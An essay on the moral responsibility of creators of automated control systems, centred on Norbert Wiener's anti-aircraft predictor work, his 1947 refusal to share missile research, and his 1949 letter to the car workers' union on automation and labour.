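# The moral responsibility of those who create automated control systems

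## Automated control and what it means to be responsible for it

An automated control system is a machine that senses its surroundings, compares what it senses with a goal, and acts without a person choosing each action. Examples include thermostats, ships' autopilots, guided missiles and some AI programs. The scientists, engineers and companies that create such systems are seldom present when the systems act, and someone else usually decides where to use them. This raises the question of whether the creators are responsible for what happens. Toolmakers have always faced some version of this question, but automation makes it more pressing because the designer of an automatic machine makes choices in advance that the user of a hammer makes on the spot.

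Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised the question publicly in the 1940s. His work on anti-aircraft guns had led him to it.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to volunteer his services (Najafi and Galison, *The Ontology of the Enemy*, 2003). He spent the following years on a device to help gunners on the ground hit aircraft.

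A heavy anti-aircraft shell could take twenty seconds or more to reach its target, so the gunner had to aim at where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. The simplest way to predict that position is to multiply the aircraft's measured velocity by the shell's time of flight and add the result to its measured position. Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, explained why this goes wrong. Instruments and their operators make errors, rough air pushes the aircraft about, and no pilot flies perfectly straight. The velocity estimate is therefore slightly off, and multiplying it by twenty seconds can make the error large enough for the shell to miss.

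Better predictions of an aircraft's path looked possible because pilots are less free to manoeuvre than they seem. As Wiener (1948) pointed out in *Cybernetics*, too sharp a turn knocks the pilot unconscious or breaks up the aircraft. The controls also take time to change the aircraft's position, and a pilot under fire tends to fall back on his training. An aircraft's past path therefore gives some information about where it will go next.

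Wiener's first design worked well on straight stretches, but when the aircraft changed course the prediction overshot enormously. Making the circuit more sensitive improved its predictions on straight stretches but made the overshoot worse. He needed a rule for balancing these faults, and he chose to minimise the mean square error, which is the average over time of the squared distance between the predicted position and the actual one. He could do mathematics with this rule, but he admitted that it was a poor stand-in for shooting aircraft down. Squaring gives large errors great weight, so a shell that bursts a mile off counts as far worse than one that bursts a hundred yards off, although both are wasted.

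The method started with a recorded flight that gave the aircraft's position at each second. For each lag (one second, two seconds and so on), the autocorrelation was computed. This is the average product of two movements that far apart in the record, and it measures how strongly earlier movement goes with later movement. Quick wobbles, with periods shorter than about 13.5 seconds, were separated out because they came mostly from tracking errors. Eleven weights were then found by solving a set of equations based on what remained. In use, the predictor would multiply the aircraft's present position, and its position at each of the ten previous seconds, by these weights and add up the products to estimate the position twenty seconds ahead. It would do this separately for each of two horizontal coordinates.

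The competition was a much cruder "memory-point" method, which draws a straight line from where the aircraft was ten seconds ago through where it is now, and extends the line for another twenty seconds. If X(n) is one coordinate at second n, the forecast is

X(n + 20) = 3X(n) − 2X(n − 10).

Wiener compared the two methods on a pair of flights recorded at Camp Davis in North Carolina, counting any prediction within 40 yards as a hit. On the flight that had supplied the weights, his method scored 43 hits and the other method 41. On the second flight, the scores were 48 and 53. A follow-up letter of January 1943, in which he used his statistics at full strength, reported a similar result, with 72 hits against 77 over both flights. He concluded that his method brought no practical improvement, mainly, he thought, because an aircraft has so much opportunity to change course in twenty seconds.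 He acknowledged that two flights were a tiny sample, and he wanted data from at least tens of flights, and probably hundreds, before anyone tried to build the device.

### From gunnery to feedback

Through the failed project, Wiener and his engineer, Julian Bigelow, came to think that voluntary human movement depends on what control engineers call feedback. To test their circuits, they had needed curves that looked like the track of an aircraft. Bigelow built an apparatus in which clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall while a person chased it with a second spot, using a control that gave a misleading sense of how the hand was moving. The gap between the two spots supplied the curve. The person was constantly correcting an error, as is a gunner who follows a real aircraft through a sight. Because the gunner was a working part of the gun's control system, Wiener and Bigelow had to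 describe him in the same mathematical terms as the machinery.

Feedback is information about the results of an action, returned to whatever controls the next action. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's 1943 paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used the word for behaviour "controlled by the margin of error" between an object and its goal. For example, once somebody sets the temperature on a household thermostat, the device controls the heating without anyone deciding on each burst of heat. It measures the room's temperature, increases the flow of fuel if the room is colder than the setting, and cuts the fuel once the temperature passes the setting. Wiener noted that a badly designed thermostat can make the temperature swing violently up and down. A ship's steering engine can do the same to a rudder when its corrections are too abrupt or too late.

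Engineers were already familiar with feedback control. James Watt's governor had regulated steam engines by feedback, and James Clerk Maxwell had published a theory of governors in 1868. Wiener and his colleagues treated governors, gunners and nervous systems as instances of one thing, which they named cybernetics, from the Greek word for a steersman. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994), an earlier essay with the same title as the interview, argues that the predictor became Wiener's model for understanding the universe.

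Even with a thermostat, responsibility is divided among several people. If the pipes freeze, the fault may lie with the owner who chose the setting, the designer of a switch that sticks, or the installer who put the sensor next to the stove.

### When people answer for what a machine does

*Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012, revised 2023) lists three conditions that most accounts share for holding a person morally responsible: the person's action helped to cause the outcome, the person was able to know and consider the likely consequences, and the person acted freely. The entry treats control over events as part of the causal condition. For machines it is better to keep control separate, because an engineer can contribute to an outcome without having any power to stop it.

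It is usually easy to establish that the creators of an automated system contributed to what it caused, but hard to judge how much that contribution matters. The designers of an automated decision system set its rules in advance and may never see the people those rules affect years later.

Knowledge is more difficult, because a person can be at fault for not knowing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who, as an experiment, released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It spread much faster than he expected. The computer scientist Batya Friedman asked whether he was negligent, given how little experience anyone then had with such programs. Nobody could offer that excuse today, because what a creator ought to foresee depends on what the field has already learned.

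The control condition leads to the claim that there is a "responsibility gap", where a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that as people lose the ability to direct or interrupt complex machines, it becomes less reasonable to hold them responsible for what the machines do. An example from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven suggests a reply. A drunk driver may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash, but he chose earlier to drink. A creator who releases a machine that nobody can stop has likewise made an earlier choice. This reply closes the gap only where the creator could have foreseen the loss of control, so it depends on the knowledge condition.

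The last condition is that the person had a real alternative, which is why we excuse people who act under coercion. Scientists more often plead that somebody else would have done the work. Wiener came close to this plea in the introduction to *Cybernetics*, dated November 1947, where he wrote that suppressing the new science would only deliver it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". This is a no-difference argument, the claim that refusing is pointless, or not required, because others would step in. It casts doubt on how much refusing achieves, but it does not show that the scientist lacked an alternative. Anyone can refuse, as Wiener had already done when he declined to give a missile engineer a copy of his wartime paper on prediction.

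Moral responsibility is also distinct from legal liability, which settles who must compensate the injured. A manufacturer may owe damages even if nobody there acted wrongly, and some wrongs break no law. The computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn tells of a programmer who wrote the software that moved an X-ray device up and down a pole. The programmer solved the problem as given and never considered that a patient might be underneath. A technician later sent the device down to table height, and it crushed a patient. Gotterbarn holds that programmers have a moral duty to consider such dangers whether or not the law requires it. Some would call this a role duty, one that comes with a job, as the duty to inspect comes with being a safety inspector. But if the programmer's role is defined narrowly as writing software that moves the device, it doesn't include a duty to consider who might be underneath.

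The responsibility discussed so far is mostly backward-looking, which means being answerable, and perhaps blameworthy or praiseworthy, for what has happened. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent harm or bring about good from now on. Gotterbarn complains that computing professionals think almost entirely about backward-looking responsibility, which encourages them to look for excuses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum makes the related point that once a court has found somebody liable to pay, everyone else may feel excused. Wiener's proposals in *Cybernetics* were forward-looking. He thought that he and his colleagues should help a large public to understand where the work was heading, and should keep their personal efforts to fields such as physiology, far from war and exploitation.

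### Intended harm, misuse and accident

The anti-aircraft predictor was built to destroy aircraft with their crews inside. Because this harm was the machine's purpose, its creators cannot call it a side effect. They can only argue that it was justified, and for the defence of Britain in 1940 that argument was strong.

Misuse is use against the creator's stated purpose or instructions. People have built mobile phones into roadside bombs, and it would be odd to blame the phones' engineers. But misuse does not always excuse the creator, because some misuse is easy to predict. The longer a company keeps selling a product after learning how customers abuse it, the less plausibly it can claim that the abuse was unexpected.

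In an accident, nobody intends the harm or sets out to break the rules. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, contributing to three deaths. Its software contained errors, its makers had tested it inadequately and exaggerated its reliability, and early reports of trouble were not investigated enough. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the case, found it hard to blame any single person. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of many hands. It does not make everyone innocent, since many of the people involved could have acted differently.

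### Neutral tools, and credit for good uses

The argument that technology is neutral, which would excuse designers from responsibility, is partly right. On this view, a device does nothing until somebody uses it and can serve good or bad ends, so only the user is responsible. People do constantly find uses that designers did not foresee, and Wiener's equations will forecast any series of measurements that is regular enough, whether or not it comes from a bomber.

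The main reply is that design makes some uses easier and others harder. Several countries use an alcohol lock, which prevents a car from starting until the driver has passed a breath test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some drivers got round early versions by keeping an air pump in the car. The lock did not determine what they did, but it made drunk driving harder than an ordinary ignition does. Design can also steer people towards a bad result, as when a website's layout tricks customers into buying insurance they did not want. The designer of such a page can hardly say that the choice was entirely the customer's. Neutrality therefore looks like a matter of degree, with a theorem about time series much closer to neutral than a finished gun predictor.

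Much the same theory had peaceful uses. Wiener's work on prediction contributed to wave filters, which separate a message from background noise. He also hoped to give artificial legs a kind of feedback. Pressure gauges in the joints and the sole would send signals to the wearer's skin, but he had little success interesting the authorities in the idea. These examples raise the question of whether a creator earns praise for good uses on the same terms as blame for bad ones.

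Credit for an automated system's benefits works partly like blame for its harms. Nobody deserves credit for a benefit they did nothing to bring about, and a company that advertises the lives its product saves cannot consistently claim that only users are responsible for the deaths. But carelessness is enough for blame, as with Gotterbarn's programmer, who wished nobody any harm, and it is not enough for praise. Someone who stumbles on a benefit, or foresees it with indifference, has been lucky. On this view, the filters reflect well on Wiener's mathematics, but the artificial leg is the better candidate for moral praise because he pursued it for the sake of amputees. Credit for one use also does not cancel blame for another, because the people who gain and the people who suffer are usually different.

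Economists call that last difficulty an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in a decision. The person who decides does not count it. Wiener had something like this in mind when he objected to judging automatic factories by "the money they save", a worry he took to the car workers' union in 1949.

Three questions help in judging responsibility for any particular machine: what its creators knew and could do, whether people could intervene in time, and who was harmed without having a say. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which was equipped with the Aegis automatic tracking system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people who had no say in the matter. Two warships nearby had identified the aircraft correctly, but their captains did not object because they assumed that the *Vincennes* had information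 from Aegis that they lacked.

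## Wiener's refusal to share his missile research, 1946–1947

The Tufts Daily's *An Action in the Tufts Tradition* (1999) recounts that in 1946 an engineer working on missiles for Boeing asked Norbert Wiener for a copy of one of his papers. Wiener had written it during the war for the National Defense Research Committee, a government body that organised weapons research, and it was now out of print. He refused. In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* published his reply, with a note describing the engineer only as a research scientist at "a great aircraft corporation".

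In the same month, Wiener cancelled a talk at a conference on high-speed calculating machines because the military was paying for it. The conference was probably the symposium that Harvard and the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance held at Harvard from 7 to 10 January, although Ginger Strand's *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* places it at MIT. The programme in *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery* (1947) lists 34 speakers but no talk by Wiener, although Julian Bigelow, his engineer on the anti-aircraft predictor, registered to attend.

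Staying away from the military put scientists at a disadvantage. At the symposium's opening session, an admiral offered all scientists the use of the Navy's calculators, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Symposium of Calculator Experts Opens New Computator Laboratory*, and very few such machines existed elsewhere. Universities had also grown used to military money. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column for the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, put the wartime research contracts of Harvard, MIT and Columbia at more than $200 million. Wiener later refused grants from the Department of Defense. The historian Ronald Kline, cited in Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017), thinks Wiener received less acclaim as a result. Cybernetics in the United States meanwhile became centered in two laboratories that the military funded.

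### The argument of the letter

The published letter, Wiener's *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), is short, but it contains a fairly complete argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Supplying scientific information can contribute to grave harm, as the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed.
2. Once information about a weapon spreads, somebody will almost certainly use the weapon.
3. Guided missiles can only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and they do not protect civilians at home.
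4. Scientists who do weapons research end up giving unlimited power to the people they least trust with it.
5. Wiener does not want to take part in bombing defenceless people.
6. He must therefore take responsibility for whom he informs, and he should not help this engineer.

Scholars customarily answered any serious enquirer, and Wiener thought the free exchange of ideas one of the great traditions of science. His argument began with the modest claim that giving information is "not a necessarily innocent act", so the custom needs limits when lives depend on the answer.

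Premise 2 is too strong. European armies held stocks of poison gas throughout the Second World War but largely did not use it in battle, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Wiener was writing little more than a year after Nagasaki, when it was natural to assume that governments use whatever weapons they have. His argument still holds if they are only likely to use them.

The claim about guided missiles is the weakest. It fits the German V-2 rockets that had fallen on London, which were too inaccurate to hit anything much smaller than a city. But a guided missile can also shoot down a bomber, and Wiener himself had worked on predicting aircraft paths during the war. Nothing in his reply suggests that he knew, or asked, which kind of missile the engineer was building. If it was meant to shoot down bombers, the case for refusing was much weaker.

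Premise 4 concerns control. Neither Wiener nor the engineer would choose a missile's targets once it was in the arsenal, and neither could call it back once it was in the air. Wiener's last chance to affect the outcome was therefore when somebody asked him for help. In the version of this premise that Technology and Society quotes, the scientist "ends with the responsibility for having put unlimited powers" in untrustworthy hands, but a later reprint leaves out the words about responsibility. The fuller wording makes the better argument because it implies that a scientist who gives up control of his work remains answerable for it.

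There is also a gap between the last two steps, because not wanting to bomb people is a reason to withhold a paper only if supplying it would be a way of taking part in the bombing. That assumption is a claim about complicity, which is responsibility for knowingly contributing to another person's wrong. Wiener knew what the paper would be used for, because the engineer had told him what the project was. He acknowledged that his contribution would be slight. He pointed out that the paper belonged to the government, which was free to supply it, and said that he could "only protest *pro forma*", since anyone who made enough effort would get hold of it.

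Wiener withheld his own research, but he opposed the secrecy the military had imposed during the war. It had restricted what scientists could tell each other, even when they were working on the same project. He warned that continuing this policy in peacetime would lead to "the total irresponsibility of the scientist" and eventually to the death of science. Presumably he reasoned that a scientist who sees only one component of a machine cannot judge what the whole machine is for, and so cannot decide whether to help build it. Wiener conceded that he was now censoring his own ideas and that this might seem arbitrary, but he objected to censorship in which the scientist has no part.

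### Withholding a paper and suppressing a science

Later that year, Wiener wrote the introduction to *Cybernetics*, in which he seems to take the opposite view. He believed that the new machines had "unbounded possibilities for good and for evil", and that scientists could only hand them over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". Scientists could not choose to suppress the techniques, he wrote, because the techniques "belong to the age" and suppression would leave them to the worst engineers. Some of his colleagues hoped that a better understanding of people and society would outweigh whatever the new field added to the concentration of power, but Wiener called this "a very slight hope".

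One explanation is that he changed his mind. According to Triclot's *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (2006), Wiener at first thought he could destroy his work or keep it to himself. He later concluded that others would soon reach the same results, perhaps without his concern for the consequences, and that it was better to publicise the invention, particularly the computer. Wiener's 1956 autobiography, quoted in Technology and Society, describes a decision to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity".

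But he continued to refuse. In November 1948, after *Cybernetics* had appeared, he published a second article, *A Rebellious Scientist After Two Years*. Strand quotes him as still seeing no reason to give an army officer or "the kept scientist of a great corporation" results that he expected them to use badly. He evidently thought he could hold both positions at once.

Wiener's refusal to help the engineer was mostly consistent with publishing his book. Someone may accept that a field will develop whatever he does and still decline to supply a particular weapons project. A paper sent privately to a missile project also helps only the people building the missile, whereas a book for the general public reaches people who might object to the missile. Wiener's dislike of military secrecy was a reason both to refuse the engineer and to publish the book.

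His pledge about the future is harder to reconcile with *Cybernetics*. He ends the letter by saying that he does not expect to publish anything "which may do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". Almost any good theory of automatic control may do that. His wartime report on prediction, dated February 1942, came out as a book in 1949, according to a reference list in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015). If this was the paper the engineer wanted, which seems likely, Boeing could now buy it. Wiener's refusal to the engineer is consistent with his later policy, but the pledge is not, and he did not keep it in any literal sense.

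### If someone else would do the work

Wiener's admission that the engineer could get the paper elsewhere invites the no-difference argument. The best-known test of this argument is a case the philosopher Bernard Williams published in 1973. George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. When George says he objects to such weapons, the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George declines, the job will go to a chemist without scruples who will push the research along faster.

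If only consequences count, George should apparently take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams thought this reasoning leaves out something important about George, which he called integrity. It treats George's opposition to the weapons as one more factor to weigh, although that opposition is among the convictions that make his life his own. Williams also held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what others do. If the other chemist takes the job, that responsibility for what he makes there is his.

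Williams stipulated that the replacement was certain and that he would be more zealous. In real cases a replacement is usually only likely, and may be slower or less able. Suppose that a scientist could finish a component of a missile in 12 months. If he refuses, there is a probability *p* that the company finds a replacement, who finishes it in *t* months, counting the time spent on hiring. Otherwise the component takes 24 months. The expected time after a refusal is

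*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × 24,

and subtracting 12 gives the average delay. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | *p* | *t* | Expected time | Effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An equally good replacement is likely | 0.9 | 12 | 13.2 months | 1.2 months later |
| A slower replacement is likely | 0.9 | 15 | 15.9 months | 3.9 months later |
| A slower replacement is harder to find, because others refuse too | 0.5 | 15 | 19.5 months | 7.5 months later |
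| A more zealous replacement is certain, as in George's case | 1.0 | 10 | 10 months | 2 months sooner |

Refusing can make a difference even if somebody else will probably do the work. With a 90 per cent chance of a replacement, the refusal still delays the work by almost four months if the replacement is slower. That delay matters a great deal if the war ends or governments agree to a ban in the meantime, and very little if the missile would have sat in storage for those months. A less able replacement may also build a less accurate missile, which could kill more bystanders.

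Wiener's refusal to share his paper probably caused only a tiny delay, because the engineer had only to write to the agency that owned it. Delay is a better reason for withholding new work, because few people could have replaced Wiener as a mathematician. But he came to believe that others would soon do such work without him. Given his own view of the situation, then, he could not justify the refusal mainly by how long it would delay Boeing.

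The remaining defenses of Wiener's refusal are integrity and example. The usual objection to integrity is that it lets scientists avoid doing wrong themselves while other people suffer the consequences. This objection has some force in George's case, because future victims would suffer from his refusal. It has much less force in Wiener's, because nobody stood to be worse off if he withheld the paper. But integrity alone cannot justify a refusal, since a scientist who sincerely believed in bombing cities would act with integrity by helping. Wiener's argument also requires that the missile was likely to be used for serious wrong, so it matters that his premise about missiles was too sweeping.

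Wiener clearly considered how his example might affect other scientists. He wrote that he was drawing their attention to the letter so that they could make "their own independent decisions" in similar situations. If a public refusal leads others to refuse, replacements become harder to find, as in the third row of the table. Considering this effect also addresses a circularity in the no-difference argument, in which each scientist who goes along because others would gives those others the same reason to go along.

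It is doubtful that many scientists followed Wiener's example. According to Strand, scientists at General Electric did often discuss the questions he had raised, and the affair helped inspire Kurt Vonnegut, who worked for the company, to write a story about a professor who can destroy weapons with his mind and walks out on the generals. The *Atlantic*'s editor called Wiener's indignation typical of many American scientists, but Fenwick thought that most of them were enjoying their new prestige and salaries. Wiener himself reported in 1948 that the scientist was becoming a "morally irresponsible stooge in a science factory" faster than he had expected, so he can't have believed that many were following him. When the historian Steve Heims, whom Technology and Society quotes, later asked mathematicians and scientists about Wiener's social concerns, they typically answered that he had been a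 great mathematician but an eccentric.

### Four objections

Fenwick admired the refusal and called Wiener honest and courageous, but he thought the position confused. He argued that nobody can tell which results will prove useful to an army, so a scientist who suppresses some of them ought to suppress them all. This is a fair criticism of Wiener's pledge about future publications, but not of the refusal itself, because Wiener did not have to guess what a missile engineer would do with the paper.

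Fenwick also asked how anyone could object to missiles while condoning the "normal" bombing of cities, and why it should be worse to kill a civilian than a conscript. Wiener did not condone the bombing of cities in his letter, and his complaint about "defenceless peoples" covers ordinary bombs as well. The distinction between civilians and soldiers is defensible too, since soldiers, even unwilling ones, pose a threat that a child in a city does not. Fenwick was more convincing when he said that Wiener should not put all the blame on the military. Scientists, Einstein among the first, had themselves proposed the atomic bomb to the government. But that gives scientists more responsibility than Wiener said, which is hardly an argument against refusing. Finally, Fenwick argued that research had become a collective enterprise under the control of business and the state, so that one person's refusal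 was "a brave but utopian gesture" and only socialism would help. He was probably right that lone refusals could not stop the missile programme, but that does not show that Wiener was wrong to refuse.

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, denied that scientists have any special responsibility for what society does with their discoveries. In October 1945 he told a meeting at Harvard that responsibility for the atomic bomb lay with the government and the people, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Prof. Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945). He developed this view in *Scientists and Social Responsibility*, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed in March 1948. He had first presented the paper in December 1946, according to BookBrainz's entry for it, so it was not a reply to Wiener. Bridgman argued that a physicist who had to ensure that people put his discoveries only to good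 uses would spend his life forecasting those uses and lobbying for laws to control them. He would do both badly, and his physics would suffer. Bridgman thought society should control the uses because it has the means to do so.

Bridgman was right that nobody can guarantee how others will use a discovery. But Wiener claimed a much smaller duty, to refuse help when he had good reason to expect a grave wrong. He could see what a missile project was for without any forecasting. The duty is not special to scientists, since a machinist who knew the same facts about a part he was making would have it too. Society can hardly control research that its citizens have not heard of, and military research was largely secret. Bridgman came close to granting this in a 1950 book. In a passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he wrote that scientists can appreciate some aspects of the relation between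 science and society "better than anyone else", and that if they do not insist on them nobody will. That is a good argument for Wiener's decision to educate the public.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, agreed with Bridgman about pure research but felt the guilt more keenly. In a 1947 lecture, *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), he said that the physicists "have known sin". He doubted that scientists could take much responsibility for the results of their work, because they cannot foresee what a study will eventually produce, apart from knowledge. He thought that telling them to take responsibility did little more than tell them to feel "properly uncomfortable". This seems true of someone studying cosmic rays, but much less true of someone who supplies a method to a weapons project. A great deal of work on automatic control is closer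 to the second case, because the builder of a guidance system knows what it is supposed to steer.

Jacob Bronowski, a mathematician and writer, objected on democratic grounds in 1956. In *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist*, he argued that people who tell scientists "you should not have disclosed that" are asking them to make decisions that belong to the nation. He said the only man who had taken such a decision on himself was Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. The comparison does not fit Wiener. Fuchs overrode his government's decision by giving away information it had chosen to keep secret. Wiener told the engineer to apply to the government, which remained free to say yes. A democracy is entitled to decide whether to build missiles, but that does not oblige every mathematician to help when a company asks.

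### Artificial limbs

Wiener continued to do applied work, but he left computing, where most of the money came from military agencies, and turned to designing prostheses for disabled people, as Triclot describes. Around 1950 he and Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at MIT, were working on a glove for the deaf. It split speech into high- and low-frequency bands and sent each band to a vibrator on a different finger, in the hope that wearers could learn to recognise words by touch. In the early 1960s he urged doctors and engineers in Boston to build an artificial arm that would respond to the faint electrical signals in the muscles of the stump. They built what became known as the Boston Arm, but finished it only after his death in 1964.

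Like a gun predictor or a guided missile, these devices measure a signal, filter out the noise and act on what remains. But the person most affected by an artificial arm decides whether to wear it and can take it off, while the people underneath a missile have no say in its use.

It is less clear how much credit Wiener deserves for the glove and the arm. The glove never came into general use, and surgeons and engineers did most of the work on the arm. Soviet engineers had already built an artificial hand that worked on the same principle, so somebody would probably have made such an arm without him. If a likely replacement excuses the maker of a missile, then Wiener earns no praise for the arm either. It is more plausible that people are responsible for their own contributions in both cases, in proportion to what they did and what they intended. Wiener can then claim credit for proposing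 the arm and for the years he spent on the problem, and the people who built it can claim most of the rest. He may also have made more difference by working on the arm than by refusing Boeing, because missile projects had plenty of money to replace him, while very few mathematicians of his ability were working on artificial limbs.

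## Wiener's letter to the car workers' union, 1949

In the spring of 1949 Philip Alger, of General Electric's industrial controls department, visited Norbert Wiener to ask for advice on servomechanisms, which are motors that use feedback to correct their position. In May another GE employee asked him to lecture to the company's control engineers. Wiener refused both, as the historian David Noble recounts in *Forces of Production*. He had refused the missile engineer in much the same way, but this time he also looked for the people who stood to lose. He approached a researcher he knew and then an official of the typographers' union, but the unionists were too busy with immediate disputes. On 13 August he wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers (UAW).

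### The factory without employees

*Progress without People* (Noble, 1995) prints the whole letter, in which Wiener described the machine he would have recommended to the company. Photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments would supply readings to a small, cheap, fast computer. The computer's output would turn shafts, and other sensors would measure the shafts' actual positions and send them back to the computer. A thermostat uses the same kind of feedback loop, but without a computer. Because engineers could give the computer new instructions for each job, the same equipment could make many different products. Wiener expected this equipment to lead to a car assembly line with no workers.

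Ford was already automating, but with cruder machines than those Wiener had in mind. In its first eighteen months, the company's Automation Department approved some 500 devices at a cost of $3 million, and expected them to raise production by 20 per cent and eliminate a thousand jobs. According to Noble, these were mostly special-purpose machines for pressing, cutting and passing along parts, with little flexibility and almost no feedback or computing. Wiener was warning Reuther about machines that would replace labour "on the level not of energy, but of judgment".

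Wiener guessed that a critical situation would arise within ten to twenty years. A war would bring it sooner, because industry would have to replace the workers who had joined the forces, and large-scale unemployment might then follow within two years.

Wiener had turned the company down because he did not want to be responsible for this. But he thought that if he kept quiet, the work would pass to people less friendly to organised labour, so he offered Reuther a choice. The union could "steal a march" on the corporations by helping to produce the machines and securing the profits for an organisation that served workers, or it could try to suppress the ideas. Wiener promised to back either choice and asked for no payment. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would probably look for a company with an honest and liberal labour policy, although he knew of none that was both honest enough to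 trust and strong enough to keep control of the results.

Suppressing the technology was hopeless by then. In November 1946 *Fortune* had published a proposal by two young Canadians, J. J. Brown and E. W. Leaver, for a factory with sensors, a computer, servomotors, feedback and mechanical arms. Wiener told Reuther that the ideas were "very much in the air", and he had already written in *Cybernetics* that nobody could suppress them. If an honest company shared its savings with the workers it no longer needed, a competitor that kept the savings could undercut it.

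Union ownership was a more serious proposal, because the profits could have supported members who lost their jobs. But the UAW would have needed capital and engineers, and its customers would have been the companies it bargained with. It would also have earned the most by replacing as many workers as possible, many of them members of other unions. The idea still has supporters. Portside's *why trade unions should fund automation* (2018) uses Wiener's phrase and suggests that unions should try to steer automation.

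### What the union did

Reuther telegraphed four days later that he was "deeply interested" and wanted to talk once his negotiations with Ford were over. He asked whether Wiener could come to Detroit. The Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) lists correspondence between them up to 1952. Early in the Korean War, Wiener warned Reuther that some businessmen and military men saw war spending as a chance to get rid of the unions for good.

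The UAW bargained for a share of the gains from automation and never went into the business of making automatic machinery. The year before Wiener wrote, it had won a contract at General Motors with a yearly wage rise based on technological productivity, according to a union history, UAW. In 1949 it won employer-paid pensions at Ford. In 1955 Ford agreed to pay into a fund that topped up state unemployment benefits for laid-off workers. That year Reuther told Congress that the union welcomed automation, provided that workers shared in the benefits. He had also wanted a say in production decisions and access to the companies' books, but the companies refused both. Some on the left thought he had given up too easily, and accused him of telling strikers at Ford not to fight progress.

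These gains were real and reached far more people than any firm run on Wiener's advice could have, but they went mostly to people who already had jobs in the industry. A wage rise tied to productivity does not help someone the company would have hired but no longer needs.

### Competing with slaves

Wiener wrote that workers who compete with slaves, whether human or mechanical, "must accept the conditions of work of slave labor". This is a claim about prices, since an employer who can choose between a person and a machine will not pay the person more than the machine costs for the same work. Suppose a machine costs $8,000 a year to buy, run and repair, and does the work of four people. Then nobody can get more than $2,000 a year for that work, however skilled they are and however strong their union is. At Ford, $3 million for a thousand jobs comes to $3,000 a job. A factory worker at the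 time earned a little less than that in a year, so the devices would have paid for themselves in little more than a year, even without the extra production.

The argument holds only for work that the machine can do. If a machine takes over part of a job, the rest may become more valuable, as when a machinist stops turning cranks and spends the time on difficult cuts. As long as machines are scarce, it is also more profitable to use them where their advantage is greatest and leave other work to people, though not necessarily at a wage they can live on. The comparison with slavery is purely economic, since running a machine does not wrong it in the way that slavery wrongs a slave.

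In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener repeated the argument, calling the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor". He predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like a joke. He argued that giving a man a repetitive factory task that needs only a tiny part of his brain degrades him almost as much as chaining him to an oar and using him as a source of power, so he did not want to save the jobs for their own sake. He objected to what happens to people when the task disappears. He had written in *Cybernetics* that the average person might soon have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for, and that the answer was "a society based on human values other than buying or selling". In a 1949 essay that was unpublished in his lifetime and is quoted by BeyondTHC, he feared that the routine worker would be "not worth hiring at any price".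 If factories went on valuing people as they did, he expected "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty".

Most people pay for food and rent out of their wages, so where a society makes no other provision for them, a fall in their wages has much the same effect as a judgement that they matter less. An economist might answer that a wage measures how scarce a skill is and was never meant to measure what a person is worth, and Wiener could agree without giving up this point. His criticism is of how a society distributes income, over which engineers have no special authority. But it gives them a reason to care what kind of society they are handing their machines to, and Wiener used it that way.

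### Are displaced workers an externality?

Critics of automation sometimes say that companies treat people as externalities. Wiener did not use the word in his letter, and it became common among economists only in the 1950s. Noble makes a similar charge when he writes of the degradation of humanity into "mere disposable factors of production". Economists who use the word in this context, such as Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in their 2019 work on AI and inequality, apply it to the effects of innovation on wages, not to the workers themselves.

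The term "externality" is better applied to a loss that falls on a person than to the person herself. A company counts a worker's wages carefully while she is on the payroll. Once it dismisses her, it doesn't count the harm to her, which can include months without income, a skill nobody wants, or a house in a town where the main employer has stopped hiring. The charge that companies treat such losses as externalities is often true.

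Economists would still separate her case from the standard example, a factory whose smoke damages its neighbours' health. Because the factory does not pay for the damage, it produces more smoke than it would if it did. An aircraft maker that saves money by exposing passengers to a greater risk of a crash causes the same sort of harm. The dismissed worker, however, loses because the price of her labour has fallen, and the owners gain from that fall through higher profits or the customers through cheaper cars. Economists call this a pecuniary externality. If markets work well, it moves income from some people to others without waste, so they do not count it as inefficiency.

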